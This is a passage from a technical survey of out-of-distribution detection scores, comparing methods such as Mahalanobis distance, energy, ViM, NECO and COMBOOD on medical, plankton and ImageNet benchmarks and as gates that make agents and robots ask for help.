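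Ren and colleagues then let the model decline to answer when a score was bad, and measured the average quality of the remaining outputs. For summaries, relative Mahalanobis distance beat perplexity at almost every rate. For translations, perplexity was better when the model declined up to about 65% of inputs, and relative Mahalanobis distance was better beyond that. They conclude that perplexity is better at rejecting near inputs and relative Mahalanobis distance at rejecting farther ones. The curves plot quality against the share of inputs declined and leave out how novel those inputs were, so they don't show this directly. With the summed ranks, the summariser declined Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the CNN and BBC articles until it was declining about 30% of inputs.

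## Medical and plankton images

The image results so far come almost entirely from everyday photographs of animals, vehicles and objects. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether the same scores rank highest on medical and plankton images. Both build on OpenOOD's code, so most of the scores they test also appear in the ImageNet comparison.

### Three medical tasks

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 scores on three medical tasks. Each task has a near group, a far group and a separate group with only a covariate shift:

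| Task | Covariate shift | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG: tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue in stained tumour slides | Other scanners | Other cancers, in humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR: name the instrument, if any, in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3: tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in one type of brain MRI | Another scanner, another type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans of the same people | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

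Whether a shift counts as covariate or near depends partly on how badly the classifier is likely to do. CT scans of the same people keep their labels, which would normally make them a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues call them near because CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly, so they expect the classifier to be unreliable. In MIDOG's near group, unlike ImageNet's, the three known classes still apply, because a dividing cell from another cancer is still a dividing cell.

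### The ImageNet order almost reversed

The next table sets average AUROCs over the three medical tasks beside Zhang and colleagues' figures for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | ImageNet-1K: near | Medical: near | ImageNet-1K: far | Medical: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.9% | 86.4% | 65.4% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 48.7% | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 53.2% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
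| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 71.6% | 90.2% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 55.4% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 80.8% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 49.7% | 96.1% | 67.5% | 99.5% |

(Energy stays within half a point of maximum logit on the medical averages, at 48.8% and 62.8%.)

On near data, the rankings of these seven scores on ImageNet and in medicine have a correlation of −0.79. The two Mahalanobis scores rank last on ImageNet but among the top three in medicine. Within medicine, however, the near and far rankings are the same except that ViM and last-layer Mahalanobis distance swap places, and those two are within about two points of each other. In all nine medical groups, scores that use only features average higher than scores that use only logits or probabilities.

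The 96.1% for the several-layer version is probably too high, because Gutbrod and colleagues fitted its layer weights partly to novel images from the same near datasets they used for testing, though not to the test images themselves. Lee and Kang showed how much this kind of fitting can inflate a detector's score. But the fitting can't fully explain the result, because the several-layer version also reaches 99.2% on MIDOG's other scanners, which weren't used for the fitting.

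All these figures come from one trained network per task and 181 to 427 known test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

### A new cancer or a new scanner

MIDOG makes it possible to separate the disease from the equipment. Two of its near datasets come from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol. The other five change the scanner or stain as well as the cancer. These averages come from the detailed results:

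| Score | Scanner changes | Cancer changes | Both kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.2% | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 58.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0% | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| Energy | 54.5% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Maximum softmax | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 55.5% | 50.9% |

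When only the cancer changes, last-layer Mahalanobis distance beats the energy score by 0.2 points. Its lead grows to 9 points when the equipment changes too, so most of the advantage of feature distances on this task comes from detecting how the image was made.

Gutbrod and colleagues draw this conclusion for the several-layer version, which includes early layers that respond to edges and colours. They consider this sensitivity useful because a classifier trained on little data may fail on another scanner. It is much less useful to a pathologist who wants a warning about an unfamiliar cancer on the usual scanner. Every last-layer score in the table performs close to chance at that task.

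### Scores below chance

On the surgical task, several scores rate novel images as more familiar than known ones. The worst case is EndoSeg18, which shows robotic instruments in operations on pigs. When the classifier labels an image "grasper", its average confidence is 79% for known images and 94% for EndoSeg18 images. On this dataset, energy has an AUROC of 14.4% and softmax has one of 34.6%.

Some feature distances also have this problem. Nearest neighbour scores 40.9%, while Mahalanobis distance scores 94.8%. A plot by Gutbrod and colleagues shows most of the EndoSeg18 images near the known graspers in feature space. Residual, a score that measures only the low-variance directions of the features, reaches 95.5%. The robotic instruments therefore probably resemble graspers along the main directions and differ along the low-variance ones, which Mahalanobis distance magnifies, as house numbers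 did for Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network.

Softmax scores 28.5% on the polyp photographs in the far group because the classifier is very confident that they contain no instrument. Only ten of the 1,000 photographs do contain one, so the classifier is nearly always right. Gutbrod and colleagues count the classifier's high confidence as a failure of the detector, but it would not be a failure for a surgeon who wanted warnings only about wrong labels.

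The smoke results seem to come from a flaw in the data split. With moderate smoke, softmax has an AUROC of 23.8%, nearest neighbour 24.0% and last-layer Mahalanobis distance 38.3%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instrument, where it has little effect on the classifier's output. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 24%, which means that smoky images usually score as more familiar than clear ones.

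The clear test images all come from one operation that was not in the training data. The smoky test images come from five operations, four of which supplied the training images. The network may therefore recognise the operation despite the smoke. This overlap is similar to Balachandran's finding of memos on both sides of a benchmark, and it makes the smoke group a poor basis for ranking detectors.

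### Plankton with two kinds of far data

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 scores on images from Daya Bay in southern China. It divided 92 categories into 54 known classes, 26 near ones and 12 far ones. The near classes are mostly other plankton, some of them very similar to known classes. For example, one type of copepod counts as known when it carries eggs and as novel when it doesn't. The far classes are mainly bubbles, particles and body fragments. A second far group contains general images, such as CIFAR photographs, house numbers, scenes and textures.

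Han and colleagues' main tables give each score on whichever network suited it best, which mixes the effect of the score with that of the network. Their appendix allows a fairer comparison. These are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-50, with the miss rate at 5% false alarms in the last two columns:

| Score | AUROC: near | AUROC: bubbles and particles | AUROC: general images | Missed: near | Missed: bubbles and particles |
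|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 94.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 32.9% | 30.0% |
| ViM | 94.0% | 97.0% | 99.98% | 44.6% | 18.7% |
| Energy | 93.8% | 90.4% | 60.3% | 31.6% | 39.9% |
| Maximum softmax | 93.4% | 92.2% | 81.4% | 42.3% | 43.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.6% | 93.3% | 99.98% | 74.2% | 39.3% |

Energy leads Mahalanobis distance by 8 points on near data but trails it by 40 on general images. This is one of the clearest ranking reversals between a logit-based and a feature-distance score on a single network, and it has the same form as the invented cat-and-dog example.

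The plain and relative versions of Mahalanobis distance also swap ranks, in the direction Ren and colleagues' explanation predicts. The relative version is 6 points better on near data and 1.4 points worse on general images. The same reversal occurs with three other ResNets and a DenseNet. It did not occur in OpenOOD's group averages, where the relative version was better in every group.

The general images make the reversal look more important than it would be at sea, because they include subjects a plankton camera will never photograph, such as house numbers. The camera will constantly photograph bubbles and particles, and energy and Mahalanobis distance miss almost the same share of those. ViM misses less than half as many, but it misses more new plankton than energy does, even though its near AUROC is slightly higher. A monitoring team would have to decide whether it is worse to miss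 new plankton or to miss bubbles and particles.

### Which scores kept their place

Han and colleagues trained nine networks in all. The next table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over six of them, four ResNets and two DenseNets:

| Score | Near | Bubbles and particles | General images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 94.0–94.9% | 93.9–95.2% | 94.6–98.3% |
| ViM | 91.9–96.3% | 94.9–97.6% | 99.8–100.0% |
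| Maximum softmax | 93.4–94.4% | 91.7–93.0% | 81.4–85.9% |
| Energy | 93.8–94.7% | 90.2–93.2% | 60.3–75.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.5–93.4% | 91.6–96.7% | 99.4–100.0% |
| ReAct | 71.3–93.7% | 62.1–91.3% | 50.7–78.4% |
| ASH | 54.0–91.9% | 46.3–91.3% | 28.7–73.5% |

Han and colleagues list nearest neighbour and ViM among the scores that depend least on the network, and ReAct and ASH among those that depend on it most. ASH led both ImageNet-1K groups with a ResNet-50, but when the ResNet-50 was trained on plankton images, ASH was close to chance on near data and far below chance on general images.

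With all six networks, energy beats Mahalanobis distance on near data but loses to it on general images. Its lead on near data ranges from 10.4 points on the largest ResNet to 1.3 points on one of the DenseNets, which is about as much as results vary between training runs. Energy can still do well on general images, reaching 94.1% with a vision transformer.

Han and colleagues also tested whether more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Across the twenty combinations of five scores and four networks, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with near AUROC, 0.61 with AUROC on bubbles and particles, and 0.25 with AUROC on general images. The last correlation was not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than twenty independent points would provide, because there are only four accuracies and the transformer's, at 90.5%, is well below the others.

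### Few classes, little data or different equipment

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that detectors based on feature distances do better on medical images because these images vary less than everyday photographs and fall into fewer classes, which may produce more compact clusters of features. They measured the variation in pixel brightness, which has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in MIDOG and PhaKIR and 0.23 in ImageNet. But they didn't test whether lower variation makes the features more compact, or whether the detectors' ranking changes with the number of classes.

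With few classes, logits carry much less information than a feature vector. On the two-class Alzheimer's task, softmax, a rescaled softmax and GEN have the same AUROC in every group, because all three rank images by the size of the difference between the two logits. But the number of classes can't be the main reason Mahalanobis distance succeeds. It trailed softmax on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and detects general images almost perfectly on plankton networks with 54 classes.

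A shortage of data should have the opposite effect. Tajwar and colleagues blamed small training sets for poor covariance estimates, and MIDOG has only about 1,900 training images for a network with 2,048 features. Mahalanobis distance still beats softmax by 7 points on MIDOG's near group. Pre-training the medical networks on photographs or videos may have helped, but neither team compared them with networks trained from scratch.

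Differences in equipment and texture explain more of the results. Plain Mahalanobis distance does well when the novel images come from another scanner or another kind of camera. It loses its advantage over energy on new cancers from the same scanner, and falls behind energy on new plankton from the same camera. With five of the six networks, it beats energy on bubbles and particles, which also come from the same camera but look less like plankton than another copepod does.

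ImageNet fits this account less well. OpenOOD's far datasets also come from other sources, but plain Mahalanobis distance trails softmax on them by 11 points. Photographs from two websites may differ less than slides from two scanners. Testing this would require changing the equipment and the classes separately, with the same type of network, in each field.

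## Scores that combine features and logits

On plankton images, energy was better at detecting new plankton and Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting general photographs. A score that uses both logits and features might do well on both. Several such scores exist, differing mainly in how they combine the two.

### Adding a logit for "none of these"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the classifier an extra class for novel inputs and compute its logit from the features. Their score works as follows:

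1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the logits depend only on the features and the final layer's weights, with no constant added.
2. Take the features of 200,000 training images and find the $D$ main directions that account for most of their length. These directions span the main subspace. $D$ is 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones.
3. For a new image, measure the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the main subspace. This is the residual, $\lVert h_\perp\rVert$.
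4. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, which makes its average over training images equal to the average of their largest logits. The result is the "virtual logit".
5. Put the virtual logit beside the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score.

The following score ranks inputs in exactly the same order as that probability:

$$s_{\text{ViM}} = \alpha\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert - \log\sum_k e^{f_k} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average largest logit}}{\text{average residual}}$$

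ViM is the energy score plus a rescaled residual. An input looks novel if its logits are small, its residual is large, or both.

For an invented example, take a cat-and-dog classifier whose training images have an average largest logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, so that $\alpha = 2$. Four images arrive:

| Input | Logits | Log-sum-exp | Residual | Virtual logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
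| Ordinary cat | 10, 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Fox (near) | 6, 5 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| House number (far) | 10, 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| Wolf (near) | 8, 6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |

Suppose that the log-sum-exp and the residual of known images are independent and normally distributed, with means of 10 and 5 and a standard deviation of 0.91 each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, energy flags images with a log-sum-exp below 8.5, the residual alone flags values above 6.5, and ViM flags scores above 3.4. Energy catches only the fox, the residual catches only the house number, and ViM catches both.

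Combining features and logits can make detection worse, as it does for the wolf. Energy alone would flag the wolf, but in ViM the wolf's small residual cancels the evidence from the logits, so it scores as slightly more familiar than the ordinary cat.

Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness. They tested ViM on a BiT network trained on ImageNet, and these are the AUROCs:

| Novel dataset | Average residual | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
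|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.5% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.8% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.1% | 97.7% | 98.9% |

ViM beats both of its parts on every dataset, which is good evidence that the parts carry different information. On iNaturalist, where the residuals are smallest, ViM comes only third among the nine scores tested, behind KL matching and ReAct. ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool detectors, and OpenOOD counts the other three datasets as far. The later OpenOOD tests on ImageNet-1K are therefore a better guide to how ViM handles new classes, and in those tests it ranked much lower on near data than on far data.

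### Multiplying instead of adding

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, start from a pattern called neural collapse. When training continues long after a network labels all its training images correctly, the features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the means spread out at equal angles. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed that the average feature vector of novel images also becomes nearly perpendicular to the class means. Their score measures how much of an input's feature length lies inside the main subspace. For vision transformers, they multiply this share by the largest logit:

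$$s_{\text{NECO}} = -\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{main}}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\,\max_k f_k$$

The share cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a small residual can make up for weak logits. If the part of the cat's features inside the main subspace has a length of 10, its share is $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2} = 0.89$, and the product is 8.9. The wolf's largest logit is 8, so its product can't exceed 8, however small its residual is, and stays below the cat's.

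The limit also weakens the response to large residuals. The house number has the same main part as the cat and a 60% larger residual, but its product is only 13% lower, at 7.8. If real features behave like this, NECO should lose less than ViM on near shifts and gain less on far ones.

NNGuide, from Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies the log-sum-exp by the input's similarity to its neighbours:

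$$s_{\text{NNGuide}} = -\left(\log\sum_k e^{f_k}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i\cos(h, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of training image $i$, $e_i$ is the log-sum-exp of its logits, and the sum runs over the $m$ training images with the largest $e_i\cos(h,h_i)$. An odd training image that the classifier is unsure about has a small $e_i$, so it has little influence. Park and colleagues use $m=10$ and take the neighbours from a random 1% of the training set.

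With a ResNet-50, the energy score missed an average of 40.0% of novel images across five datasets at a 5% false alarm rate, and the nearest-neighbour score missed 42.7%. Adding the two scores lowered the miss rate to 34.0%, multiplying them lowered it to 33.5%, and NNGuide lowered it to 27.8%. The simple combinations thus achieved about half of NNGuide's improvement over energy, and the rest came from how NNGuide selects and weights the neighbours.

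Park and colleagues present NNGuide as balancing near and far detection. They test it on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, textures and two sets of scenes, but none of these five datasets consists of new classes chosen to resemble the known ones. They follow an earlier survey in calling iNaturalist and OpenImage-O near, while both count as far in OpenOOD.

Another weakness, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out, is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector, but energy grows roughly in proportion to it. A novel input whose similarity to its neighbours is 0.6 can get the same score as a known input whose similarity is 1 if the novel input's feature vector is about two-thirds longer.

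### The same combinations on newer networks

Müller and Hein ran ViM, NNGuide and NECO on the same networks, with near datasets included. SwinV2-B, the transformer on which energy and Mahalanobis distance changed places, is a good test of whether combining scores removes the trade-off. The table adds ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT3-B, another transformer. All three had pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The figures are miss rates at 5% false alarms on SSB-hard (near) and iNaturalist (far):

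| Score | SwinV2-B: near | SwinV2-B: far | ConvNeXtV2-B: near | ConvNeXtV2-B: far | DeiT3-B: near | DeiT3-B: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 47.8% | 13.9% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 65.2% | 45.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.3% | 6.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 73.7% | 9.7% |
| ViM | 75.7% | 1.7% | 47.7% | 1.1% | 75.7% | 4.8% |
| NNGuide | 72.5% | 3.5% | 53.5% | 3.3% | 68.4% | 9.3% |
| NECO | 48.7% | 5.8% | 45.9% | 2.8% | 64.8% | 24.2% |
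| Mahalanobis, normalised | 62.0% | 1.6% | 46.9% | 1.3% | 62.8% | 3.1% |

On SwinV2-B, ViM and NNGuide behave much like feature-distance scores. They miss far fewer iNaturalist images than energy does, but their miss rate on SSB-hard is about 25 points higher. NECO's miss rate on SSB-hard is less than a point higher than energy's, and it misses fewer than half as many iNaturalist images.

How far ViM trails energy on near data depends on the network. On SSB-hard, ViM matches energy with ConvNeXtV2-B but trails it by 10.5 points with DeiT3-B. ViM compares better with energy on NINCO, the near dataset without known objects. There it matches energy with DeiT3-B and beats it by 3 points with ConvNeXtV2-B, though it trails by 12 points with SwinV2-B. NNGuide beats energy by 9.5 points on NINCO with DeiT3-B.

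NECO is more consistent, with a lower miss rate than energy in 14 of 15 comparisons across the three networks and five novel datasets. The exception is SSB-hard on SwinV2-B. NECO's gains on far data are smaller than ViM's, as the invented example suggests. On DeiT3-B, it misses five times as many iNaturalist images as ViM.

Over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the average miss rate is 41.9% for ViM, 44.8% for NNGuide, 46.0% for NECO and 53.0% for energy. Combining scores therefore helps on average, but normalised Mahalanobis distance, which uses no logits, has a miss rate of only 34.9%. Correcting a fault in one score can thus reduce misses more than combining it with another score.

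NECO's small loss on near data does not carry over to every network. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested two networks trained on CIFAR-100: a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and a ResNet-18. NuSA is an older score that also measures the share of a feature vector's length inside a subspace, without using the size of the logits. These are AUROCs:

| Score | Transformer: CIFAR-10 (near) | Transformer: SVHN (far) | ResNet-18: CIFAR-10 (near) | ResNet-18: SVHN (far) |
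|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 92.7% | 96.7% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.4% | 93.9% | 55.9% | 80.0% |
| ViM | 94.8% | 95.6% | 67.6% | 86.1% |
| NuSA | 94.5% | 94.3% | 70.3% | 88.4% |
| NECO | 95.2% | 96.7% | 70.3% | 88.6% |

On the transformer, Mahalanobis distance does better than energy on the near shift and worse on the far one, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. NECO comes within 0.3 points of the better of the two on both shifts. On the ResNet-18, NECO behaves like a feature-distance score, 5 points behind energy on near data and 12 points ahead of it on far data.

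The ResNet result may not involve logits. Ben Ammar and colleagues introduce the multiplication by the largest logit specifically for transformers, and NECO scores almost the same as NuSA on the ResNet-18. If they left the logit out for the ResNet, the loss on near data comes from the feature share alone, and including the logit might have reduced that loss.

### COMBOOD: two distances and no logits

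*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines two distances into one score meant to handle both near and far shifts, but it uses no logits. The first is the nearest-neighbour distance $d_{\text{NN}}$ between unit-length feature vectors from the last layer before classification. The second is a Mahalanobis distance $d_{\text{M}}$ computed from the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. The Mahalanobis distance ignores class labels and uses a form of shrinkage that adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

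With the sign changed so that higher means more novel, and leaving out a constant, the score is

$$s_{\text{COMBOOD}} = \sqrt{n}\,\log d_{\text{NN}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\text{M}}^2$$

where $n$ is the number of features. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the two parts complement each other because scaling vectors to unit length discards their magnitude, while the extreme values bring some of it back. They ran the score on OpenOOD's networks:

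| Training set and group | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10: far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100: near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100: far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet-1K: near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-1K: far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

COMBOOD has a higher AUROC than nearest neighbour alone in five of the six groups. On CIFAR-100, it gains 3.5 points on far data but loses 1.4 on near data, so the combination creates the trade-off it was meant to remove. The ImageNet near result is inconclusive because that group includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O but leaves out SSB-hard and NINCO.

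The formula may explain the CIFAR-100 result. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the nearest-neighbour term is bounded, while the Mahalanobis term can grow without limit. When an image produces very unusual activations, the Mahalanobis term dominates the score. That helps with house numbers, where COMBOOD reaches 97.7% against 84.2% for nearest neighbour. On near images, the Mahalanobis term is weak and mostly adds noise.

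COMBOOD's gain is uneven even on far shifts. It beats nearest neighbour on house numbers and textures but does worse on handwritten digits (77.7% against 82.4%) and scenes (77.9% against 79.4%).

### One weighted score or two thresholds

Rajasekaran and colleagues add their two terms without weights so that users do not have to choose any, but the scale of each term still determines its influence on the sum. ViM's constant equalises the averages of the virtual logit and the largest real logit, but not how much they vary. In the cat-and-dog example, the rescaled residual varies twice as much as the log-sum-exp, so it has twice the influence.

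Wang and colleagues tried multiplying $\alpha$ by various factors. They could easily improve results on a particular dataset, but found it hard to do so on all datasets at once, and their original value was the best compromise.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a logit-based score and a feature-distance score each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on known inputs, follow normal distributions and vary independently. A shift raises their means by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. A sum with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then separates novel from known inputs by

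$$\frac{w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}$$

standard deviations. The best weights are proportional to $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, so they depend on the novel data. If a near shift moves only the logit-based score and a far shift moves only the feature-distance score, each requires a zero weight where the other requires all of it.

The alternative is to keep the scores apart, give each its own threshold, and flag an input when either score is too high. The next table gives calculated miss rates with the overall false-alarm rate fixed at 5%:

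| Shift | Logit score alone | Feature score alone | Equal weights | Double weight on features | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit score rises by 3 | 9% | 95% | 32% | 62% | 14% |
| Feature score rises by 3 | 95% | 9% | 32% | 15% | 14% |
| Both rise by 1.5 | 56% | 56% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Separate thresholds work much better than a sum when only one score responds strongly, because the other score can't offset it. The sum is better when both scores respond weakly, since each may fall below its own threshold. A user who expects new classes at some times and a faulty camera at others has good reason to prefer separate thresholds.

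Park and colleagues tested a similar-looking combination, the minimum or maximum of energy and nearest-neighbour similarity. Each gave the same result as one of the original scores. The scores were probably on different scales, so one was nearly always larger than the other. A fair test would first convert both to a common scale, such as their percentile among known inputs.

Suppose a system ran energy and ViM on SwinV2-B, each with its own 5% false-alarm threshold, and flagged an image if either score did. Müller and Hein's figures imply that it would miss at most 47.8% of SSB-hard and 1.7% of iNaturalist, the lower of the two scores' miss rates on each dataset. But it would wrongly flag between 5% and 10% of known images, depending on how often the two scores raise false alarms on the same ones. These extra false alarms matter more for an agent that checks every input over a long task.

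### Keeping the joint false-alarm rate at 5%

Each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm, which statisticians call the multiple-testing problem. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies the statistics of multiple testing to novelty detection.

The usual first step is to turn each score into a p-value using held-out known inputs. If 19 of 999 such inputs score at least as high as the new input, the new input's p-value is $(19+1)/(999+1) = 0.02$. P-values put energy, ViM and any other score on the same scale, and computing them requires no novel data.

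With two detectors, the simplest rule flags an input if either p-value is at most 2.5%. This keeps the joint false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average, however closely the scores are related. The rule is stricter than necessary when the scores tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs. In that case, the user can take the smaller p-value for each input in a second held-out set and choose the cut-off that flags 5% of those inputs.

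The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard multiple-testing rule, also uses weak agreement between detectors. With two detectors and a 5% limit, it flags an input if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. For independent scores the joint false-alarm rate is exactly 5%:

$$1 - (0.975^2 - 0.025^2) = 0.05$$

In the example above, this rule misses 44% of novel inputs instead of 46% when both scores rise by 1.5. When only one score rises, by 3, it still misses 14%. The improvement is small because few inputs have both p-values between 2.5% and 5%.

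None of these rules limits the miss rate, and the false-alarm limit holds only while known inputs resemble the held-out ones. A new scanner or camera can raise the false-alarm rate well above 5%, even if every image belongs to a known class.

### Choosing one detector automatically

A system could choose the best detector for each task instead of combining detectors. *MetaOOD* (2024) describes a meta-learner, a model that learns to make this choice for new tasks without labels.

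A selector that uses only the network and the known data must choose the same detector for SSB-hard and iNaturalist on SwinV2-B, although energy is far better on one and ViM on the other. To choose the better detector for each, it also needs some information about the novel data, such as a description of what might arrive or a sample of unlabelled inputs from where the system will run.

Even a perfect selector between ViM and energy might not gain much over a good combined score. Suppose half of the novel images resemble SSB-hard and half resemble iNaturalist. On SwinV2-B, ViM alone would miss 38.7% of them and energy alone would miss 30.9%. A selector that chose energy for every SSB-hard image and ViM for every iNaturalist image would miss 24.8%, while NECO, a combined score, would miss 27.3% without a selector.

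## Choosing a detector that decides when an agent asks for help

A novelty score can also control an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The simplest method is a gate, which lets the agent act while the score is below a threshold and otherwise makes it stop or ask for help. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a working gate that uses Mahalanobis distance in a network's feature space to switch between a learned controller and a fallback.

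### Agents that ask a mentor

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent ignored it and kept running to the right, since that had always earned the reward. This is a near shift, because only the position of one small object changes.

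A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor. Whenever the score crossed the threshold, the mentor chose the next action. Five of the scores, including maximum softmax, maximum logit and entropy, used the agent's action probabilities or logits. The sixth was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. Trinh and colleagues applied it to the raw images and, separately, to the agent's features.

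The agent reached more coins over 1,000 levels with every gate. The five action-based scores did about equally well. Deep SVDD did clearly better than they did when it used the agent's features, and slightly better when it used raw images. But a gate that triggered help requests at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action-based scores.

The timing of the requests probably explains this. The action-based gates triggered requests mostly at the far right wall, after the agent had run past the coin. Random requests come throughout the level, so the mentor often takes over before the mistake. Deep SVDD on features also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the coin's appearance.

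The thresholds are further evidence of the same weakness. Trinh and colleagues set them at percentiles of the scores from training, and a threshold that would flag 20% of training steps also triggered help requests on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The action-based scores therefore had nearly the same distribution before and after the shift.

Trinh and colleagues trained two gates on the new levels to find out what a better gate could achieve. A real user could not do this. The gate given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The gate given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no score computed from those features could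 have detected that the coin had moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 environments. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, includes 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. The shifts include larger mazes, harder game levels and new block colours, so most are closer to near shifts than to far ones. Each request for help lowers the reward by a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per action, and the final result is an average over several values of $\alpha$.

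No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Logit-based scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun test. Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings, so tuning might have helped it. They also state the Deep SVDD rule backwards in their appendix, where the agent asks for help when the anomaly score is *low*. If the code follows the appendix and not the main text, the comparison is weak evidence about feature distances.

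Gates trained with access to the test tasks and the expert did much better in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple for many of these tasks.

### Robots and faults

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine scores on robots that had learned from human demonstrations. In simulation, the robots did four tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and the shift was a camera that moved up 10 cm partway through. Two real robot arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Their shifts were a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a green towel in place of the usual white or grey one.

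The most consistent score was logpZO, which uses a generative model to convert each observation back into random noise and flags observations whose noise is unusually large. It ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 on real robots. PCA-kmeans, a feature-distance score, measures how far an observation is from the nearest of 64 cluster centres. It ranked in the top three in only 3 of the 16 simulated comparisons but 7 of the 12 real ones. The real tests used at most 50 runs per setting, so small differences in rank mean little. The nine scores compared did not include a classifier's logit-based score or Mahalanobis distance.

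*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports how well several scores, including Mahalanobis distance, detected a real robot's failures on tasks it had trained on and on new tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Nearest neighbour (cosine) | 53.5% | 70.4% |
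| PCA-kmeans | 64.2% | 61.6% |
| Random network distillation | 62.8% | 55.1% |
| logpZO | 61.8% | 67.4% |

(Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another on normal data, and scores the error of the imitation.)

Nearest neighbour goes from last to first. But the reported uncertainties are as large as 10 points, so its reversal with Mahalanobis distance could be partly due to chance. The split between seen and unseen tasks also differs from the split between near and far shifts.

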